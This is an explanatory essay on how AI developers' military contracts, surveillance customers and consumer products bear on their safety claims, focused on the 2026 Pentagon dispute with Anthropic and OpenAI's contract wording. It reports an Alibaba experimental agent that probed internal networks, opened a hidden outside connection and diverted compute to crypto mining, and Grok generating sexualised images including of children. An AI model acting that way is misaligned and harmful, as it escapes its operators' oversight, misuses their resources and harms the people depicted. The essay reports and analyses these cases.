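# Judging an AI developer's safety claims by its customers, contracts and other products

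## What is safety credibility, and what do AI developers sell besides their main models?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers publish safety test results for their models, plans for dealing with severe risks, and lists of prohibited uses. Regulators, buyers and journalists rely on these statements because few of them can look inside the companies. The developers are also businesses that sell other products, and their customers include armies, intelligence agencies and many teenagers.

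Suppose a company publishes test results showing that its new model refuses to help people build weapons, and sells the same model to a defence ministry. The sale doesn't change the results, but some readers will trust them less because they think a company seeking military contracts has a motive to test its models too leniently. Others won't change their minds, or will trust the company more, because a ministry that relies on a model in wartime has strong reasons to drop a supplier whose model misbehaves. Which reaction makes more sense depends on what the company claimed and what might have made the claim false.

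In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). All four companies also have a published safety framework, which is a plan for how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do if they appear.

A safety claim is a developer's statement about how its models behave, what it has tested, what it will do in future, or which uses it forbids. Safety credibility is how strongly an outsider should believe such claims, given the developer's competence, honesty and incentives. A developer's portfolio is all its customers, contracts and product lines.

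### Which safety claims an outsider can check

Claims about model behaviour are the easiest to check. If a developer says its chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent, anyone with an account can ask it. Researchers run standard tests of this sort on public models, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade nine developers, uses several of them. But researchers can only test models they have access to, and a government may have a different one. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models only for US national security customers, which "refuse less" when they handle classified material. Published results for the public Claude are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses.

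Claims about testing are harder to check. A developer may report that its staff spent weeks trying to get dangerous biological information out of a model before release. Outsiders can read the report, but they have to trust that the testing happened as described unless independent testers also had real access to the model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its method that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

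Nobody can check a developer's promise about its future conduct when it is made, so the best available evidence is whether developers have kept earlier promises. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold.

Claims about forbidden uses appear in a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anyone can read the rules. Finding out whether customers keep to them is another matter, and with classified work even the developer may not know. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. (Amodei also maintained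 that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, the uses it says it will refuse whatever the price, because a human kept the final decision.)

The published rules may also differ from the ones that bind a particular customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans work on weapons, including targeting and fire control, as well as battlefield management and predictive policing. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. But the policy lets Anthropic write different restrictions into contracts with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate, so a reader who wants to know what an intelligence agency may do with Claude needs to see the contract. The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's contract papers with Anthropic and its rivals, and many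 of the pages were heavily redacted.

### Competence, honesty and incentives

Competence is whether the developer can find out what it claims to know. An honest developer can still publish a wrong result if its testers never try the prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. Honesty is whether the developer reports what it found, including the embarrassing parts, without misleading readers.

Competence and honesty about safety don't always go together, as two Chinese cases in the Future of Life Institute's incident list show. During a routine training run, an experimental agent at Alibaba began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, but the research team had not noticed. That counts against the team's competence at monitoring, but the researchers then described the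 episode in a paper, which counts in favor of their honesty. DeepSeek's case was the reverse. The security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing more than a million records, including users' chats. Someone locked it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning, but DeepSeek never replied. That silence isn't a lie, but it gives outsiders no basis for trusting the company the next time it describes its own security.

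Incentives are what the developer gains if people believe the claim and what it loses if the claim turns out to be false. Military sales matter most directly here. The institute worries that defence contracts push a company to put capability and speed ahead of safety, and to relax its usage policy. That seems right but incomplete, because military buyers do care about some kinds of safety. In September 2026 a US appeals court sided with the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A buyer with that worry will reward a developer whose models work dependably and penalise one whose models refuse. Selling to it may give the developer more reason to back up a claim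 that its model will not fail without warning, and less reason to back up a claim that the model will refuse certain requests.

There is some direct evidence of the pressure against refusals. Two of the documents The Intercept obtained show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimise how often its models would refuse military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such term.

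The same papers show the Pentagon buying safety claims as well as models. All four 2025 contracts require the developers to carry out "risk forecasting" exercises for the military, in which they predict what could go wrong with their own future products. The rationale in the contracts is that these companies know best what is coming, which is plausible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and wants independent assessment instead. Her objection to that conflict would hold even if every forecast so far had been competent and honest.

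### The portfolios in late 2026

The table lists what seven developers sell besides general access to their main models. Most entries rely on evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered up to 3 June 2026, updated where the record shows later changes. A dash means the institute lists nothing of that kind, though something may still exist.

| Developer | Defence and intelligence work | Surveillance or policing customers | Consumer products with documented harm | Current rule on military use |
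| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude for US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon from November 2024; Pentagon contract from July 2025; Pentagon blacklisting from March 2026 | The US National Security Agency, according to Axios in April 2026 | — (the main misuse case involves Claude Code, a programming tool) | Ban on weapons and targeting, which government contracts may modify; red lines on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
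| OpenAI | Counter-drone systems with the arms maker Anduril from December 2024; Pentagon contracts from June 2025; classified networks from February 2026 | — | Lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths; failure to alert police to a future mass shooter | No general ban since January 2024; by the company's account, its contract excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
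| Google | Place on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract from December 2022; deal for Gemini on classified networks, reported in May 2026 | Israeli government and military, through Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Settled lawsuits over Character.AI chatbots; lawsuit alleging that Gemini drove a user to suicide | No pledge against weapons or surveillance since February 2025; a general statement against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight |
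| Meta | Llama models for US and allied governments from November 2024; battlefield headsets with Anduril | — | Jury verdict on child safety on its platforms; allegation that it let minors use romantic chatbots | Ban, with an exception for the United States and its allies |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Pentagon contract from July 2025; Grok in Pentagon systems in 2026 | State and local governments among its target customers; live data from X for the Pentagon | Grok's mass production of sexualised images, some of children | Public emphasis on capability for soldiers; no limits of its own on record |
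| Microsoft | Place on the same $9 billion cloud contract; launch partner for Meta's government offer of Llama | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Mistral | French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces; joint development with the drone maker Helsing; Airbus partnership from May 2026 | — | — | Leaves decisions on use to the customer; keeps the right to choose customers |

Microsoft's row has few entries because the institute does not grade the company, so the gaps are not evidence of a clean record. The policing column is nearly empty because none of the institute's 37 indicators covers police customers. A developer could sell to dozens of forces without receiving a mark for it.

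The biggest change since June is in who supplies the Pentagon. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90% of classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models. Michael expected to finish by the end of September, and praised ChatGPT and Grok as replacements on Maven, the Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Anthropic is still challenging its exclusion in court. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost in September, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in November. Anthropic's row could change again within months.

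A contract listed in the table can cover much more than a software licence. The Intercept found that under the 2025 contracts, the military may brief the four developers on its missions and plans, and the developers advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company post its engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The amendment's section on oversight of the system is entirely blacked out. A supplier with staff in a military command has different incentives from one that only sells the command a subscription.

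Deciding what belongs in a portfolio also takes judgement. Character.AI, the chatbot company in several of the lawsuits, is legally separate from Google, and Google insists that Character.AI designed and ran its own models. The plaintiffs called Google a "co-creator" because former Google employees founded the company, and Google gave it money and technology and later rehired the founders. Meta backs Scale AI, which won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May 2026, but the two are separate businesses. A narrow definition lets a developer move its riskier work into partners, while a wide one makes it answer for decisions it did not make. The sensible test is probably how much control the developer had, though outsiders often can't see that.

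In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. According to later press reports, the deal allowed image categorisation and object tracking and included provisions involving state-owned weapons manufacturers. Google dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over the contract. When Google signed it, the company's AI principles still included a pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On a narrow reading, the contract and the pledge are compatible, because a cloud company rents out general-purpose tools and the customer builds the application. On a wider reading, supplying object tracking to an army is close enough to what the pledge ruled out that the pledge meant little. Deciding between these readings would require knowing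 what the Israeli military did with the tools, and there is little public information about that.

Defence activities bring in 10 to 15% of revenue at Mistral, the French developer, according to a May 2026 news report cited by the Future of Life Institute. Such figures are rare in this field, and most other published figures are contract ceilings. A $200 million ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend; the developer may receive far less, and the ceiling doesn't show how much the company depends on the money. Mistral's share at least shows that 85% or more of its revenue comes from other customers, who might leave if its safety claims proved false. However, the defence share wouldn't include revenue from a customer such as a police force or an interior ministry.

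Claims that three Chinese developers have military ties come mostly from the US government, and the companies reject them or do not answer. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation; Z.ai "strongly disagrees" and calls the decision baseless. The Pentagon concluded in 2025 that Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military, and a White House memo alleged that it supported operations against American targets. Alibaba called the memo's assertions "completely false", and the Financial Times, which reported the memo, could not verify it. Alibaba's 2015 joint venture with the state arms maker Norinco is on record. DeepSeek's models have appeared in a Norinco military vehicle and in Chinese army hospitals, but an army can download an open model without its maker's help. A US official alleged in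 2025 that DeepSeek had given the military more than open models. DeepSeek did not respond to questions, and as of June 2026 it was on no US trade blacklist.

### How the rules on military use changed

As recently as 2023, several of these developers had outright bans on military use, which they loosened in different ways. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the prohibited uses in its usage policy, without drawing attention to the change, but kept a separate rule against using its tools to "develop or use weapons". That October it published a document embracing national security work, and in December it announced the counter-drone partnership with Anduril.

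Meta's rules for Llama, the family of models that it lets others download, still forbid military uses and espionage. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies, their defence contractors, and the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it widened the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

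On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its AI principles that listed "applications we will not pursue", among them weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had written the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone project. In an accompanying blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI in a "complex geopolitical landscape".

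Anthropic had begun making similar exceptions in 2024, though with more explicit limits. *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its ban on designing or using weapons and limited the exceptions to less capable models. The clause in today's usage policy depends on Anthropic's judgement of what is adequate, without specifying particular uses or classes of model.

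xAI and Mistral had no ban to drop. xAI has sought government work from early on and presents it as patriotic. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, makes the most principled case for leaving the rules to the customer: a defence ministry "has considerably more legitimacy" to decide on deployment than a company that supplies the technology. It's a serious argument. Voters can remove a government and cannot remove Mensch, and a private veto over national defence is an odd thing for a democracy to want. Its weak point is that it only works where the customer answers to voters and the law covers the use in question. Anthropic's reason for its surveillance red line is that the law has "not yet caught up" with what AI makes possible.

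Changing a usage policy is different from breaking it, because the policy describes what a developer forbids today and may never have been a promise about the future. Google's old wording is harder to excuse, since "will not pursue" sounds like such a promise. Google and Meta announced their changes and gave reasons, whereas the public learned of OpenAI's deletion because reporters noticed it. That is a small mark against OpenAI's honesty, whatever one thinks of military work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, made a stronger criticism, telling The Intercept that the labs had proclaimed firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. Her objection has force, but "autonomous systems" can include supply trucks as well as weapons, and the redactions make it hard to tell which the contracts cover.

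### Consumer products and harm

The record on AI developers' consumer products includes both established facts and untested allegations. The facts are firmest for Grok, xAI's chatbot. By Bloomberg's count, it produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X over one 24-hour period in January 2026. Researchers put the total at about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including some 23,000 depicting children. These figures are estimates, but nobody seriously disputes that it happened on a large scale. In March 2026 three teenagers filed a class action accusing xAI of producing and distributing child sexual abuse material from their photographs, which remains an allegation.

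xAI's response is a useful specimen of a safety claim. On 4 January the company blamed users. On 15 January it announced technical measures to stop "the Grok account on X" from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The Guardian then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Read literally, the announcement may have been true, since it covered one account on one platform. Most readers would have taken it to mean that the problem was over. This is the kind of gap that outsiders can find quickly when the claim concerns a public product, and could hardly find at all if the product ran on a classified network. The Pentagon had selected Grok for its own staff in December 2025, a few weeks before the images appeared.

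The central question in the lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm is causation, and the institute's list, which runs to June 2026, includes no ruling on it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety protocols in the months before it. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since replaced the version in question. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini drove his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, to suicide through a simulated romance. Google replies that Gemini identified itself as an AI and referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times. The makers of Character.AI settled five suits in 2026, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer,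 but the settlements did not decide who was right.

The effect of these cases on OpenAI's safety credibility depends on which account is true. If its safeguards failed to catch a dangerous conversation, the company was less competent than it seemed. If it knowingly removed protections, as the Raines allege, the fault lies in its incentives, and that ought to worry even people who have never used the chatbot.

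The main facts of one OpenAI case can be established without a court. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police, and the attacker opened a second one that escaped detection. Twelve employees had reportedly read the conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The company first defended its decision, saying the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later publicly apologised and promised looser criteria for referring users to the police.

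Meta's is the only case in which a jury has ruled on a company's statements about safety. A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Court filings in the same litigation allege that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use chatbots for romantic and sexual conversations, despite warnings from Meta's staff. Meta calls that account inaccurate and selective, and before the trial it asked the court to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The verdict concerns the platforms, so the chatbot allegation remains unproven.

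## What did the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon show about developers' promises?

When a customer wants more than a developer's usage policy allows, the two usually settle it in private, and the public sees at most a revised policy. But in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly, and the lawsuits that followed revealed their emails and some of their contract terms. The Pentagon wanted the same thing from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so outsiders can compare how four developers responded to the same customer.

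### From the July 2025 contracts to the refusal

The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 this policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that pick and attack targets without human supervision). For almost two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it one of the four contracts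 worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the clause.

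By then a military operation had strained the talks. On 3 January US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon was alarmed when an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used. Anthropic denied that the question signalled disapproval. Amodei, apparently in the same episode, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

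Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official running the negotiations, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He gave two reasons for the surveillance limit: existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Both limits rest partly on safety claims about how Claude behaves, which a supplier is well placed to make. The surveillance limit also rests on a moral objection, and a supplier has no special authority on moral questions.

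Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

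On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon had sent new wording, but a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with legalese that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

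OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks the same day. Google and xAI made similar deals. By May, when the press reported Google's, all three rivals from the July 2025 round had agreed to supply these networks on the terms Anthropic had turned down, or similar ones. Only OpenAI published extracts of its contract.

### The designation and the two court rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. He justified it with a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, that it had demanded an approval role in military operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

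Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The case in San Francisco concerned a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" national security systems. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the designation under this law was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and failed to meet the law's definition of a risk. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that some of the agencies it sued had taken no final action against it. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

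The government's factual case had shrunk by then. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model after delivering it to the military. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Lin traced that distrust to the company's public statements.

In the Washington case, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Reuters reported that the majority also rejected the charge of retaliation that Lin had accepted, so the rulings didn't differ only because they concerned different statutes. Judge Karen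 LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Together, the two rulings kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain and lifted the wider bans. Lin's finding about remote access doesn't resolve the appeal judges' main worry, that an overly constrained model might stop working during an operation. A model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, which should catch frequent refusals but probably not rare ones.

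Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a reversal would settle only whether the government may exclude Anthropic in this way. Neither court had to decide whether the company's limits were wise, or whether anyone in the military had kept to them.

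### The government's case

Someone can accept the government's argument without wanting to spy on Americans. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't reasonably embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He wants officials who answer to voters to set the terms of war, much as Arthur Mensch of Mistral would leave decisions on deployment to defence ministries.

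There is also a practical argument against the red lines. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would not find it reassuring. The red lines are hard to apply, too. One official complained to Axios of a "considerable gray area" around them, and Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on what illegal surveillance of Americans means. It isn't obvious that an AI company would interpret the phrase better than they do.

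Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, who objects to developers forecasting their own risks, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that should be left to states.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to sell is a weak veto when the buyer has three alternatives, but a stronger one when the product is already part of working systems. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and during that time it depended on a company it said it didn't trust. That dependence is a good reason to replace a supplier whose terms you can't accept, but a much worse reason to forbid every military contractor to buy Claude for unrelated work. Lin called that ban illegal and baseless.

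The appeal to democratic control is weakest on surveillance, where the law has gaps. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group at Georgia Tech, notes that US agencies can lawfully buy phone location data, browsing histories and financial records. Until recently nobody had the staff to analyse it all, but AI can now do that work. The group reports that Anthropic asked for a contract term against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. The group is more sympathetic to the Pentagon's wish for flexibility on weapons, since combat is unpredictable and autonomous systems are already being used in the war in Ukraine.

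The judges who sided with the government also gave a reason that is hard to reconcile with its position on weapons. At the oral argument, Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were explaining why the Pentagon might reasonably exclude Claude. But unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, and the models that replaced Claude are unpredictable too.

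### A promise kept at a price

Anthropic's refusal looks like a costly signal, an action that is informative because an insincere company would be unlikely to accept the cost. The cost came from Hegseth's threat, which Amodei had heard two days before answering, rather than from the July 2025 contract, whose ceiling of $200 million over two years was small for a company that investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that if the full set of measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue overall. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

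These are a plaintiff's estimates of its own losses, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin answered that her preliminary injunction of 26 March had held off most of the harm. The refusal also won admirers, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, and admiration is commercially valuable to a company that markets itself on safety. So the net cost was probably well below the headline estimate, though nobody could have been sure of that on 26 February.

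The compromise wording Anthropic turned down is better evidence than the money. OpenAI's deal the next day showed that a developer could agree to "all lawful purposes" and still announce red lines to the public. A company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to do the same. However, if Michael was right on 4 March that the two sides were "very close", Anthropic may have been about to accept wording that outsiders would have had to examine as closely as OpenAI's.

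The refusal was narrow, which supports a less flattering reading. Amodei (2026) opened *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* by listing Anthropic's military work with evident pride. He wrote that it had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and that Claude was "extensively deployed" for tasks such as intelligence analysis and simulation. Anthropic kept working with the government after the ban. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, then the company's newest model.

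The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal reported in March, as The Intercept recounts, that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the campaign, including for "target identification". This would have surprised anyone who had read only Anthropic's public usage policy, which bans work on targeting. By Anthropic's account, the use respected both red lines because people still made the decisions to strike.

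The most serious question is whether Claude played a part in the US strike that killed 120 children at a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Reports have raised the possibility because Claude reportedly had a role in targeting. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he did not know. The public record doesn't establish how the military chose the target or whether any AI system was involved.

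Peter Asaro, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that having a human involved may matter less than it sounds. He pointed to reports that the Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems generate long lists of targets, which a person then approves. Such systems fall outside a narrow definition of autonomous weapons, even though software has done most of the targeting. The red line doesn't address how carefully the person checks each target.

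Both readings can be true because they concern different claims. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic won't sign away a limit it has publicly committed to, even under a serious threat. But it offers little evidence about how the military uses Claude, so it shouldn't do much to reassure anyone wondering whether Claude helps choose targets.

### A promise reworded

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

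The contract language on the same page was weaker than the announcement. It allowed use "for all lawful purposes", with qualifications. The model would not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit applied only where the government already had a rule. The contract also relied on existing law in ruling out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It therefore did not rule out the use of data that agencies can lawfully buy, a gap Anthropic had been trying to close. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's surveillance claim "misleading at best".

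On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars any intentional use of the system for spying on Americans at home and expressly covers commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The amendment was a real improvement, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude the case Amodei had raised in private, in which a model gathers more about Americans than anyone meant it to. The amendment did not change the wording on weapons.

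OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The extracts it published specify a dated version of only one policy, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as of 25 January 2023. The unpublished parts may do the same for other policies, but readers cannot check.

OpenAI's case relied on technical controls as well as the contract's wording. The company keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safety systems there, including classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the deal does not supply. That physical limit is harder to reinterpret than a contract clause, though a model in a data centre could still compile the sort of target list that worries Asaro. OpenAI also criticised rival labs for relying mainly on usage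 policies in national security work. Lin's findings support that criticism in the case of Anthropic, whose limits on the Pentagon she described as "purely contractual". If OpenAI's controls work as described, it may know more about how the military uses its model than Amodei knew about how it used Claude.

Amodei called OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was a rival, and he wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had dropped his company. Altman himself called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI had also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

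After criticism, OpenAI publicly reworded its promise within three days, which was better than leaving it alone. But the episode gives readers less reason to rely on its announcements, because the first one described protections that the published clauses did not clearly provide. Someone assessing the next announcement should wait for the contract language.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

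Outsiders can test a few of these statements against more than 400 pages of papers on the July 2025 contracts and their later amendments. The Intercept obtained the papers through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported on them in September 2026. As part of the two-way exchange of information with the military, for example, Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". All four contracts are meant to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

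OpenAI had promised that its own cleared staff would be "in the loop" under its Pentagon deal. The amendment of 27 February does let the company place engineers with military units, but it describes their role as helping government employees set up and use the system, which is different from checking on those employees. The amendment's section on oversight is blacked out, and could contain exactly the safeguards OpenAI advertised or very little.

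The released papers on Google and xAI have no oversight section. The companies' classified-network contracts may contain one, but The Intercept was still waiting for the Pentagon to hand those over. Later versions of the agreements list extra products and services whose descriptions the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The most disputed document is a contract version labelled "P00003". Under it, OpenAI would supply "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same label. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" is in the signed contract, and OpenAI says it rejected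 the wording in an early draft.

The government's handling of the document makes the denial harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed papers, and the Pentagon had marked none of them as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the document was not final and promised the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI's account is plausible, since contracts go through drafts and officials sometimes release the wrong file. Publishing the signed clause would settle the matter, but the section under the same heading in the 27 February contract is fully redacted.

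Even if the phrase had survived, its meaning would be open to argument. Khlaaf thinks it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its requests, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Public health staff and military analysts have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, and Anthropic advertises its own government models as refusing less. The phrase's significance depends on which refusals the developer removes, and the released text does not specify them.

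Anthropic's own lawsuit produced evidence that its red lines have a similar problem. To rebut the charge of sabotage, the company showed that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or interfere with a deployed model. Judge Lin accepted this, which helped Anthropic win. It also means the company cannot know whether the military has crossed a red line unless someone tells it. When an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the Maduro raid, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for suspicion.

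Some of the missing evidence probably exists. Claude Gov's monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. OpenAI's classifiers should produce records too, and its cleared staff may be able to read them but could not publish anything classified. For now, a claim by either company that the military has stayed within that company's red lines depends on the word of the military or of people bound to secrecy.

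## When should conduct in one line of business change trust in safety claims about another?

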